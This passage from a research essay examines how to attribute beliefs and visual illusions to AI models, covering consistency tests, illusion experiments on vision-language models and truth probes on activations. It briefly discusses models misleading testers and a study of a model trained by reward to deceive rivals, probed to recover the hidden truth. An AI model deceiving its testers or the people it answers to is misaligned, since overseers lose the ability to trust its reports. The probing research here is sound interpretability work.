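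Different beliefs may therefore belong to different entities. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in every conversation, it makes sense to attribute that belief to the model. If a user mentions her name in one conversation, only the instance in that conversation could believe that it is her name. A suspicion about a player in a game of Werewolf may depend on the reasoning in one conversation, so outputs from another conversation would be poor evidence of it.

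### Conditions that behaviour can check

A model's default belief is a claim it consistently outputs in its ordinary assistant role when it has no incentive to lie. The studies above suggest how a researcher could identify such a belief without looking inside the model. Suppose she wants to know whether a model believes Canberra is the capital of Australia.

A researcher testing whether a model believes that Canberra is Australia's capital should first check that its answers are consistent across different framings. As well as asking for the capital, she could ask how far the capital is from Sydney, where foreign embassies in Australia are, or whether to accept a bet that Canberra is the capital. Consistent answers help to rule out guesses and accidents of wording. A model that names Sydney as the capital but gives a distance that fits Canberra would fail this test, and she should not treat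 either answer alone as its belief.

Coherent answers are not enough to show that a model believes what it says, because a model playing a role can also answer coherently. The researcher should therefore make sure that the model has no assigned role. She can remove instructions to play a character, avoid questions set inside a story, and start a new conversation in case a long one has led the model to adopt another persona. If the answer then changes, the earlier one may have reflected the role rather than a belief.

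The model should also have no incentive to mislead her. Models predict their own behaviour poorly, so she can't just ask whether it has one, but she can vary what the user seems to hope for, or what the model stands to gain by a false answer, and see whether it still answers "Canberra". If it does, this shows only that the answer doesn't depend on the incentives she varied. A model with a reason to mislead everyone, including people who test it, could give the same false answer every time.

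All the answers a researcher compares should come from the same entity. If a company sends some questions to a different model, answers from two systems could look like one model contradicting itself. To learn what a model believes, she should use one version with the same settings and check that its answers agree across many conversations. To study a belief that arose in one conversation, she should ask about it there.

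Finally, the model has to understand the question. A weak model might have a settled view about a patient and still fail to work out what odds of 4 to 1 imply. Even a familiar phrase can be unclear. About 16 per cent of the reasoning traces in the Moore's paradox study included a question about what "makes sense" meant. Researchers can check for such problems by asking easy questions in the same format. If a model can't tell whether to accept a bet that Paris is the capital of France, its answer to a similar bet about Canberra is weak evidence of what it believes.

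## Visual illusion experiments on vision-language models

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can answer questions about the Müller-Lyer figure. If it said, as people do, that the lines are equal but one looks longer, it might have an internal state that represents how the lines look, separate from its judgement of their length.

The model might also be repeating what it has read about the Müller-Lyer figure, which appears in many textbooks and web pages, usually with a sentence explaining that the lines are equal although one looks longer. A model that recognised the figure could repeat that explanation even if the fins had no effect on how it processed the lines. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of the picture from what the model has learned about it.

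### Figures that only resemble illusions

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) showed eight models pictures that resemble well-known illusions but have no illusory effect. In one, the Müller-Lyer arrows had shafts of very different lengths, so the line that looked longer really was longer. The models often reported an illusion anyway.

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked models separately how things are and how they appear. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal red circles look unequal because the black circles around one are larger than those around the other. They also drew a fake version, in which the red circle that looks bigger is bigger. For both versions, they asked which red circle is bigger and which appears bigger. They made 28 genuine and 28 fake pictures covering 14 illusions,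 and checked a sample with 52 people.

GPT-4o got both answers right for 21 of the 28 genuine illusions, or 75 per cent, while the most common human answers were both right 62.5 per cent of the time. But on the fakes that matched those 21, GPT-4o got both right only three times. In 17 of the other 18 cases, it was right about the appearance but wrong about the facts, often because it gave the answer that would have been correct for the genuine illusion. Claude 3.5 got both answers right for 17 genuine illusions and for none of the matching fakes. The most common human answers to the fakes were always right.

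Recall did not cause all of these mistakes. When Shinozaki and colleagues removed the inducing elements (the parts of a picture that cause an illusion, such as the black circles), GPT-4o's score on pictures matching the fakes rose from 14.3 to 52.4 per cent. Claude 3.5's score rose only to 11.8 per cent, so the model may simply have been bad at comparing abstract shapes.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues altered 27 classic illusions in ten graded steps, for example by making two equal shapes more and more unequal. GPT-5 was right about 91.72 per cent of the original illusions but only 4.45 per cent of the altered ones. On control pictures without the elements that induce the illusion, its score fell less, from 96.55 to 52.24 per cent. Dividing the first drop by the second gives an "illusion multiplier" of 87.27/44.31, or about 1.97. A value above 1 means that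 the alteration reduced accuracy more when the familiar illusion was present. Claude Opus 4.1 had a multiplier of about 1, and all the Qwen models were below 1, which Sun and colleagues attribute to weaker vision.

GPT-5's accuracy on the altered illusions stayed at or below 5 per cent at every step, as if it had not detected the changes. Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy varied with the size of the alteration. GPT-5's accuracy on the control pictures fell as the alterations grew, even though larger differences would presumably be easier to see, so it is hard to tell what these curves show about its vision.

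Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered pictures by about 64 percentage points but lowered it on the originals by about 84. They think the instruction switched the model from recall to visual analysis. But a model would show much the same pattern if it went from nearly always answering "same" to usually answering "different" without comparing the shapes.

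### Watanabe's eight ways of asking

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. He made new drawings of 25 illusions, varying their colours, sizes and layouts. Each illusion came in normal, reversed and control versions. The reversed version swapped the inducing elements, so in the Müller-Lyer figure the outward fins moved to the other line. The control version removed the inducing elements or arranged them so that people would see no illusion.

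He asked about each picture in eight ways. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the model had to answer "top", "bottom" or "same" when the prompt:

1. falsely said that the line that should look shorter was slightly longer, then asked which looked longer;
2. asked which line looked longer, with no other information;
3. warned the model not to let appearances fool it, then asked which line looked longer;
4. asked which line was actually longer;
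5. said that the figure was an illusion, then asked which line looked longer;
6. said that it was an illusion of length, then asked the same question;
7. gave the illusion's name, then asked the same question;
8. said that the lines were equal, then asked which looked longer.

Each version had four drawings, which made 300 pictures. Watanabe put each question in three wordings and asked each wording 16 times. He tested both models with extended reasoning on and off, so he collected 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 × 4 = 460,800 answers.

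A simple count of illusion answers could be misleading, because a model may prefer the word "top" whatever the picture shows. For the 13 illusions where the model chooses between two sides or directions, Watanabe therefore used the measure

D = n_ill / (n_ill + n_other)

Here n_ill is the number of answers that name the side the illusion favours, and n_other is the number that name the other side. Both counts combine normal and reversed pictures and leave out answers of "same". Suppose the top line should look longer in 100 normal pictures and the bottom line in 100 reversed ones. A model that always answers "top" names the favoured side only in the normal pictures, so D = 100/200 = 0.5. A model that always picks the line with outward fins has D = 1.

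The other 12 illusions had yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a triangle. For these, he subtracted the share of illusion answers on the controls from the share on the normal and reversed pictures. He called an effect "stimulus-driven" if either measure was reliably above what a fixed preference or mere recognition of the figure would produce.

| Model and setting | Illusion answers about the physical fact | Illusion answers about appearance, after the truth | D after the truth | Stimulus-driven effects after the truth, out of 25 |
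|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, reasoning off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 |
| Haiku 5.5, reasoning on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 |
| Sonnet 5.5, reasoning off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 |
| Sonnet 5.5, reasoning on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 |

The models gave almost no illusion answers when asked about the physical fact, but they did give them when asked about appearance, even after being told that the lines were equal. The question "Even so, which line looks longer?" may have encouraged these answers by suggesting that one line does look longer. But it doesn't favour either line, so it cannot explain why D was so high for three of the four settings. Haiku without reasoning gave many illusion answers, but its D of 0.55 shows that its choices of side barely depended on the inducing elements.

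The false statement did not remove the effect either. Sonnet usually named the line that the inducing elements favoured, even though the prompt had just said the other was longer. On control pictures, where nothing favoured either line, about 84 per cent of the answers that named a side matched the false statement.

For five figures, however, the controls drew the same answers as the illusions:

- **Fraser spiral:** the models called circles a spiral even without the twisted pattern that makes people see one.
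- **Kanizsa triangle:** they reported a triangle when the notched discs faced outwards. Sonnet did so more often than for the real illusion.
- **Pinna-Brelstaff rings:** they said that the rings moved or shimmered without the light and dark edges that cause the effect.
- **Ouchi pattern:** they reported movement without the difference in orientation that causes it.
- **Rotating snakes:** both models said that the control rotated, but Sonnet with reasoning named the direction predicted by the order of light and dark in the real illusion. Haiku tended to name the same direction regardless, so only its answers seem to come from recognising the figure.

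In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' reasoning included the illusion's name and its typical answer before the models gave their own answers. This supports the idea that the models recognised at least some figures and recalled what people say about them.

Recall could also produce a high D. A model might have learned the general rule that a line with outward fins looks longer, and could apply it to new drawings as easily as to famous ones. If the fins moved to the other line, the model's answer would switch to that line, giving a D of 1. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, and that his data are not enough to distinguish this from something like a human illusion.

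A similar doubt applies to the physical questions. In his two-sided illusions the correct answer is the textbook one, so a model could answer correctly by recognising the figure and recalling that the lines are equal. The models did detect real differences of 10 per cent, but only in control pictures. Fake illusions like those of Shinozaki and colleagues, which combine the inducing elements with a real difference, would show whether Sonnet 5.5 compares the lines when it recognises the figure.

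### What the image encoder makes available

Open vision-language models often have three main parts. An image encoder turns patches of the picture into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into a form that a language model can process, and the language model combines them with the user's words. Researchers can therefore compare the information they decode from the encoder with the whole model's answers.

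In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared vision-language models with their visual encoders on six tasks. One task was to match a marked point in one photograph with one of four points in another photograph of the same scene. To get an answer from the encoder, the researchers compared its numbers for the marked patch with those for each candidate and chose the closest match. The encoder DINOv2 was right 81.9 per cent of the time, while a vision-language model built on it was right 17.0 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. When the task was to judge which of two objects was closer, the encoder scored 88.7 per cent and the vision-language model 65.3 per cent.

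The whole models' answers closely resembled those they gave when the researchers replaced the picture with a blank. The same direct comparisons still worked in the layers of the language model, which showed that the visual information had mostly survived. On most tasks, training the language model further also helped more than training the encoder or projector. Fu and colleagues conclude that the language model was failing to use information it had.

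Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, found that the gap between a model's internal states and its answers depends partly on whether the model has a name for what it sees. When Qwen3-VL 8B had to match familiar shapes such as stars and circles across two pictures, it was right 99.7 per cent of the time. With randomly generated squiggles it was right 57.1 per cent of the time, although comparing its internal states gave the correct match 86.1 per cent of the time. Asking it to reason step by step made its answers about squiggles worse. Teaching models made-up names for the squiggles improved their answers.

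People can match shades they have no separate names for, but Qwen often fails at the equivalent task with squiggles. Training models directly on matching helped even more than teaching them names, so they can also use this information without words.

Comparing encoders with answers is difficult partly because a poor probe reading from the encoder doesn't prove that the information is missing. In two of the models in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026), simple probes could read object and colour information less well from the adapted encoder than from later layers. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, by Takishita, Gala and colleagues, also investigates how language models may enrich weak visual features.

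Information can also be present in a model for many layers before it affects the answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, could read the visual evidence for the right answer from intermediate layers of three models, but this evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved several models' accuracy without retraining them by directing attention to the relevant parts of the image.

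These studies give good evidence that a model's answers can leave out accurate visual information. But an illusion requires a state that misrepresents the picture.

### An illusion that models could not name

Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, studied a much less familiar figure. It shows a short sloping line inside a circle, with a column of 11 dots to the right. If the line continued, it would hit the top dot. The 131 human participants chose, on average, about the fifth dot from the top, and only six chose the right one. Four models failed to name the illusion in any of 80 attempts, while the three commercial models among them usually recognised famous illusions.

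Five models answered the same questions as the human participants, and all placed the line too low. This is weak evidence of a shared illusion, because the correct dot was at the top of the column, so any wrong answer was too low. The researchers scored answers from 0 for correct to 10 for the largest possible error. A model that always chose the middle dot would score 5, and three of the five models scored between 4.9 and 5.2. Those three may have been guessing near the middle. Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the test with the correct dot in the middle of the column.

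Their internal measurements are more informative. They trained probes on the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL 32B, using 68 similar pictures with lines at different angles. The probes predicted where the line pointed with an average error of 0.71 dots. The model's answers were off by 4.22 dots when it counted from the top and 5.60 when it counted from the bottom.

The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. When the model had to complete a sentence about which dot the line would hit, the correct digit, "1", had the highest probability in the middle layers, at about 0.4 to 0.5. By the final layer, its probability had fallen to 0.04, and "5" had the highest, at 0.29. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the model found the right answer and then replaced it with the kind of answer people give.

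That interpretation is plausible but needs a better test. The digit "1" also led in the middle layers when the model had to complete "The topmost dot is the", which requires no judgement about the line. Because the correct answer was always "1", we can't tell whether the model had worked out where the line pointed or was favouring "1" for another reason. Varying the correct dot would also help distinguish these possibilities.

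Naming the illusion or telling the model to ignore prior knowledge hardly changed its average answer of 5.45, but giving it the correct answer lowered the average to 1.35. Stating the truth did not have this effect in the study of 25 illusions, but that study's prompts stated the facts and then asked how the picture looked, whereas the question here was which dot the line would hit.

These models failed a physical question about an unfamiliar illusion, while Sonnet 5.5 answered such questions correctly about famous ones. This fits the suspicion that Sonnet recalled that the lines were equal. But the models were different, and judging where a line continues may be harder than comparing the lengths of two lines.

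If the proposed account of Qwen is right, its visual states represent the line's direction accurately, and the error appears only when it produces an answer. Qwen would then be reproducing human reports of the illusion without having the illusory visual state. The reverse happens in a person who knows about the illusion, who still sees the line pointing the wrong way but can report its direction correctly.

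In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) tested models that remove noise from images on 35 pictures, each with two patches of the same colour that look different to people because of their surroundings. The models' internal activity differed between the two patches. In one model, switching off the 140 channels most sensitive to the illusion reduced this difference in a later layer by 43.8 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent for random sets of channels. But inserting the illusion-related activity into the processing of another picture produced no measurable change in the finished image.

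Ranka and Chopra call these states "perceptual phantoms". They may affect a model's processing but not its output. It is less clear that they represent the patches as different colours, because any network that takes surroundings into account might respond differently to the patches. Some untrained networks also showed effects as large as those in the trained networks.

### Telling an appearance from a remembered description

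*MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological tests for neural networks, describes a measurement that could help settle whether a model's report that a line "looks longer" comes from the picture. A researcher first trains a probe to estimate a line's length from the network's activations, using pictures with the fins scattered away from the line, and then applies the probe to real Müller-Lyer figures. If the fins distort the network's representation of length, the probe should overestimate lines with outward fins and underestimate those with inward fins, with larger errors for fins at sharper angles.

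If a model is only recalling descriptions of the illusion, a probe should recover the correct lengths from its activations even while the model says that one line looks longer. The researcher should probe the image encoder, or probe the model before it reads the question, because recalling a phrase such as "looks longer" could affect later activations. She should also check that the fins do not cause errors in the probe itself.

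A distorted reading would still not show that the distortion causes the answer. To test this, the researcher could change the activations so that the two represented lengths match, without changing the fins or the model's recognition of the figure. If the model then stopped saying that one line looks longer, its answer probably depended on the distorted lengths. If the answer stayed the same, recall would be the better explanation. She could also suppress the model's recognition of the figure and check whether it still gave the illusion answer.

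Researchers have already tried related interventions on conflicts between pictures and prior knowledge. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes swapping activations between runs in which a model answers from a picture of a blue strawberry and runs in which it answers from its knowledge that strawberries are red. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) traced the choice between picture and knowledge to the middle and upper layers of six models.

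The effect of replacing a model's activations also depends on which tokens are included. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), replacing activations at every token switched 60 to 84 per cent of answers from matching the picture to matching the model's prior knowledge. Replacing them only at the last token left 90 to 98 per cent of answers unchanged. An illusion experiment that replaced activations only at the last token could therefore miss a real effect.

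An illusion that nobody has described would make the results easier to interpret. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) gives an example from text. The paper explains how a language model counts the characters in a line, then uses this to design a "visual illusion" for the model. The illusion was a character sequence that normally marks changes in computer code, inserted into ordinary text to test whether it would disrupt the model's estimate of the line's length. Researchers could similarly study how an image encoder measures length and design a figure that should mislead it. If people saw no illusion in that figure, a model's answer that one line looked longer could not have come from human descriptions of it.

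## Reading knowledge from internal states that outputs do not show

To show that a model has an illusion, a researcher has to find an internal state that is wrong. Researchers who study factual knowledge usually look for the reverse case, in which the model's answer is wrong but its internal states single out the right one. Their main tool is the truth probe, which they train on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones.

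### How a truth probe works

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train their probes in the usual way. They start with sentences whose truth they already know, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Australia". They run each sentence through the model and record the activations at one layer for the last token, because by then attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. After subtracting the average over all the training sentences, they have a list of numbers h for each sentence. They then choose weights w so that the score

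p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations. With only two activations and weights of 2 and −1, a sentence with activations 0.8 and 0.1 has a sum of 1.5 and a score of 0.82. A sentence with activations −0.5 and 0.4 has a sum of −1.4 and a score of 0.20. Real models have thousands of activations per layer. Researchers call w a truth direction, because a sentence whose activations lie further along it gets a higher score.

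Researchers test the probe on sentences left out of its training. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every true sentence above every false one, and guessing would give 0.5. An AUROC close to 0 means the probe separates the sentences well but scores the false ones higher.

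Burns and colleagues (2022) found truth directions without labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on labelled sentences and claimed in their title that a language model's internal state "knows when it's lying". Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that these classifiers failed on negated versions of the same sentences. The classifiers had apparently learned some other property that correlated with truth in the training sentences.

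### How far truth directions generalise

Whether a probe fails on negated sentences depends partly on which layer it reads. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four small open models and report most fully on Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Probes trained on plain sentences about cities were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind from layer 4 onwards, but from layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. A probe would behave like this if it detected whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe did well on both plain and negated sentences.

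Failures on harder sentences were more persistent. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations carried information about the truth of the longer statements, but the probe trained on short lists could not read it. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two or three. Changing the subject mattered less, since a probe trained on one-operation sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple sentences about cities.

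The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each simple factual sentence, the direction they found was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. Ying and colleagues (2026) have proposed that some truth directions are general while others work for only one kind of truth, such as empirical, logical or fictional truth.

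Truth probes therefore only partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition. A probe trained on simple facts, at a middle layer and with a fixed prompt, could reasonably test whether a model's activations favour Canberra over Sydney as Australia's capital. The same probe's output would be weak evidence about whether the model accepts the conclusion of a long argument.

### When the truth and the model's own judgement differ

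Even a probe that works well on new questions may not be detecting truth. A model usually endorses its correct answers and is less likely to endorse its wrong ones, so a probe trained to pick out correct answers might pick out endorsed ones instead. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates these possibilities by looking at wrong answers that a model endorses and correct answers that it rejects.

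Lu sampled eight answers to each of several thousand questions about mathematics and film actors, from four models with up to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). For each question that produced both right and wrong answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model, in a separate turn, whether it believed each answer was correct. The probes used only activations from before that turn. Lu kept the pairs where the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers.

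A probe that detects truth should score a correct answer that the model rejects above a wrong answer that it endorses. The simplest probe in Lu's study was the average activation for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. Lu fitted it on mathematics and tested it on films, then did the reverse. In all eight tests, it scored the wrong but endorsed answer higher in most pairs (57 to 87 per cent). Lu then estimated separate directions for correctness and endorsement. The endorsement direction transferred to the other subject in every test, with AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction did worse than chance, with AUROCs from 0.17 to 0.44.

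Lu selected cases where the truth and the model's judgement conflict, so the results don't show how often ordinary probes go wrong. They do affect how to interpret a successful probe, because one that follows what the model takes to be true, including its mistakes, is better evidence of belief than one that is always right. However, Lu measured endorsement by asking the model. If a probe only detects whether the model would say "yes" to that question, we could learn the same thing by asking it.

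Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, describes a similar confusion in a game where a model knows a secret bit and should tell it to an ally but give the opposite answer to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't learn to distinguish the true bit from the answer the game calls for, because the two differ only with rivals. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. When Jayabahu trained the probe on both kinds of conversation, the AUROC was 1.000, so the first probe's low score did not show that the model had lost or disguised the truth.

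The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. Even so, a researcher who wants to know whether a probe reads truth, endorsement or the answer the model is about to give needs training examples where these differ.

### Knowledge as the share of answers ranked correctly

Gekhman and colleagues compare possible answers to the same question, so they do not have to decide how high a score must be to count as "true". They take every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect answer. The model's knowledge, relative to a particular way of scoring answers, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. In symbols,

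K = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

where Ω is the set of pairs, S is the scoring method, q is the question, a is a correct answer and ã is an incorrect one. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the correct answer has the higher score and as 0 otherwise, so a tie counts against the model.

Suppose the question is which city is the capital of Australia, and there are two correct answers and three incorrect ones, with these made-up scores:

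| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Perth | No | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| The city of Canberra | Yes | 0.002 | 0.25 |

Two correct answers and three incorrect ones make six pairs. Ranked by probability, "Canberra" is above Melbourne and Perth, and "The city of Canberra" is above none of the incorrect answers, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. Ranked by probe score, "Canberra" is above all three incorrect answers and "The city of Canberra" is above Melbourne and Perth, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. If the probe had scored "The city of Canberra" above 0.30, K would have been 1, which Gekhman and colleagues count as full knowledge of the fact. Their real example, the Volvo B58, had two correct and four incorrect answers, and K was 3/8 by probability and 8/8 by the probe.

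They call a scoring method external if it uses only the token probabilities, and internal if it can use activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average K than every external method, by more than chance would explain.

The researchers tried three external methods. The first uses the probability that the model produces the whole answer, which penalises long answers. The second corrects for length by taking the nth root of that probability, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. If "The city of Canberra" has four tokens, this raises its score from 0.002 to 0.21 and puts it above Melbourne. For the third, they show the model the question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability that the model chooses "correct" over "incorrect".

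The questions asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Gekhman and colleagues left out capital cities because there are only about 200, so a model could often guess correctly. Each of the three models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, answered about 1,700 questions. For each question, the researchers generated one answer by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled 1,000 more at a temperature of 1. If none of these matched the reference answer, as happened for 64 per cent of the questions, they added it by hand. Another language model judged which answers were correct, with above 99 per cent accuracy when checked against human labels.

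They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, the model's own answer was the correct example, and a wrong answer sampled at a higher temperature was the incorrect one. They avoided using the model's usual mix of right and wrong answers because a model mostly answers familiar questions correctly and unfamiliar ones incorrectly, so the probe might learn to recognise familiar questions instead of correct answers.

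### Answers the models ranked first but never gave

The probe had a higher average K than the best external method for every model and every kind of question. The difference averaged 40 per cent, but it was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama. These percentages are relative, so an increase in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 per cent.

Asking the models whether a proposed answer was correct worked better than either method based on the probability of producing that answer. The models could often identify a correct answer that they were unlikely to give. For Llama, asking about each answer recovered most of what the probe found.

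For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases, amounting to 9 per cent of all questions, the probe still scored the correct answer above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2 per cent when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 0.01.

An answer that never appears in 1,000 samples may still be one the model would occasionally give. If its probability is 0.001, it has a (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, chance of not appearing. Some of these answers might have turned up with a few thousand more samples. But people rarely ask a model the same question even ten times, so in practice they would almost never see them.

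Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much the missing answers affected accuracy. When the models always chose the most probable next token, they were right 21.2 per cent of the time on average. Picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 per cent. Adding the reference answer whenever the model had not produced it, then selecting the same way, raised it to 32.0 per cent. The larger gain is not available in practice, because someone has to know the correct answer to add it.

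### What else the probe could have learned

Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that overlapped with the test to keep the probe from relying on facts from its own training. For questions about marriage, they made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question. A linear probe trained on 2,000 questions also couldn't have memorised who wrote hundreds of books that were absent from its training data. It could still have learned general rules, such as that married couples often have names from the same language.

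A more specific worry is that the probe learned how likely an answer was. Its correct training examples were the model's preferred answers, and many of the incorrect ones were unlikely samples, so likelihood and correctness were correlated. The results make this a poor explanation, because a probe that had learned only likelihood would rank answers much as the token probabilities do, and would not give its top score to an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

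The form of the answers could have helped the probe pick out the correct ones. The correct training examples matched the wording of the reference answers exactly, while high-temperature sampling can produce odd or badly formed names. A probe trained on these examples could have learned to give well-formed names higher scores, which would tend to favour the reference answers that the researchers added by hand. But many wrong answers, such as "BMW", are also well formed, so this alone would not usually rank the right answer above all of them.

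Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the question and answer would help to settle this, but none of the three external methods is such a classifier. The comparison can make a large difference. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested small models on writing the conclusion of an argument. A simple classifier that used ten visible features, such as length and whether the sentence was complete, predicted correctness as well as or better than probes on the activations. For a 4-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe under the stricter marking. The models often failed by writing fragments, so their mistakes were visible in the text. The short names in Gekhman and colleagues' study leave less room for such clues but don't rule them out.

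A probe might also find something that any capable model could work out from the same text, which would be weak evidence of what this particular model knows. Researchers can check this by training a second probe on another model's activations for the same questions and answers and seeing whether it does as well. The comparison is most informative for questions where one model is right and the other is wrong, because if the models succeed and fail together, a probe on either will seem to predict both. Ashuach and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Masked by Consensus*. According to Lu, they found that disagreement between models can reveal privileged information about correctness, but that this depends on the subject. If so, Gekhman and colleagues' result for books and record labels might not hold for mathematics or medicine.

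### A correct ranking behind a bad threshold

Villuri and colleagues raise a different objection. They suggest that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the token probabilities, but that the model does poorly at turning them into answers.

The researchers gave Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions did. The researchers had made the other half invalid with one change of meaning, such as swapping two things in the sentence. The model said "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. The arguments had 30 logical structures, and the researchers trained a probe on 29 and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The probe's AUROC was 0.964.

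This knowledge is missing from the model's answers, but it seems to show in the raw scores that produce them. The model says "yes" whenever the margin, its score for "yes" minus its score for "no", is above zero. The margin was above zero every time, but it was usually larger for valid conclusions than for spoiled ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. When the researchers counted an answer as "yes" only if the margin was above about 2.9, a threshold they set using other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent. Giving the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. The examples lowered the margins until about half were negative, while leaving the order of the conclusions largely unchanged.

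Villuri and colleagues also tested what information the probe was reading. Without the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, because many of the spoiled conclusions sounded less plausible. With the premises, it reached 0.962. The premises mattered much more for spoiled conclusions that used the same words in different roles. For these, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592. A separate text encoder reached only 0.642 on the full set. The probe had therefore found some information about whether the conclusion followed and some about how plausible it sounded.

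The probe's remaining advantage over the margin was 0.076 for the smallest model, 0.010 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 for the 8-billion-parameter model, where it was barely distinguishable from zero. Even a small advantage can matter for the cases a model gets wrong. The probe was right on 63 per cent of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged.

In a second task, how plausible an answer sounded gave no clue to whether it was correct. An ant moved around a grid, and the model had to say whether a given final position was correct. The wrong positions were the correct endings of other paths, so a probe that saw only the position did no better than guessing. For short paths, the probe on the smallest model had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.587 for the margin. For longer paths, both were close to chance (0.5), so the model had probably not worked out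 where the ant ended up.

### How much of the 2025 claim stands

The bad threshold that Villuri and colleagues found can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because K depends only on the order of the answers to each question, and adding the same number to every answer's score doesn't change that order. Gekhman and colleagues also in effect compared the probe with the margin, and the probe did better. When they asked whether a proposed answer was correct, they computed the probability from the raw scores for two options alone. That probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, so it ranks answers in the same order as the margin does.

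The comparison may still have understated what the models' outputs could reveal. The prompt asked the model to answer "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and Villuri and colleagues found that arbitrary letters can badly distort a model's answers. With one assignment of letters, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03, almost perfectly reversed. Gekhman and colleagues' letters clearly worked better, since this was their best external method, but "yes" and "no" might have worked better still. They also used only one wording of each question, although their definition of knowledge covers every wording. And the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled examples, while the external methods had none. A fairer comparison would use the same examples to combine the model's answers to several prompts, much as Smolin and Wilder inferred one degree of belief from 16 questions.

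There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a probe could beat every external method. Llama 3 8B computes raw scores for about 128,000 tokens as weighted sums of the 4,096 activations in its final layer. Because there are far more scores than activations, a researcher with all the scores could normally recover the activations. A weighted sum of the scores could then reproduce any linear probe on the final layer. An earlier layer might still contain information that the final layer lacks, but to show this a researcher would have to compare the best probes on the two layers.

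In the 2025 study, a simple probe ranked answers about spouses, products, musicians and books better than three standard methods based on token probabilities, across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The probe also found some correct answers that the models would almost never give when asked directly. These results show that a single answer, or even many sampled answers, can badly understate what a model's activations distinguish, but they don't show that the information was missing from everything the model could output. The average gap of 40 per cent depends on which external methods the researchers tried, and the 14 per cent gap for Llama suggests that better methods could shrink the average a good deal.

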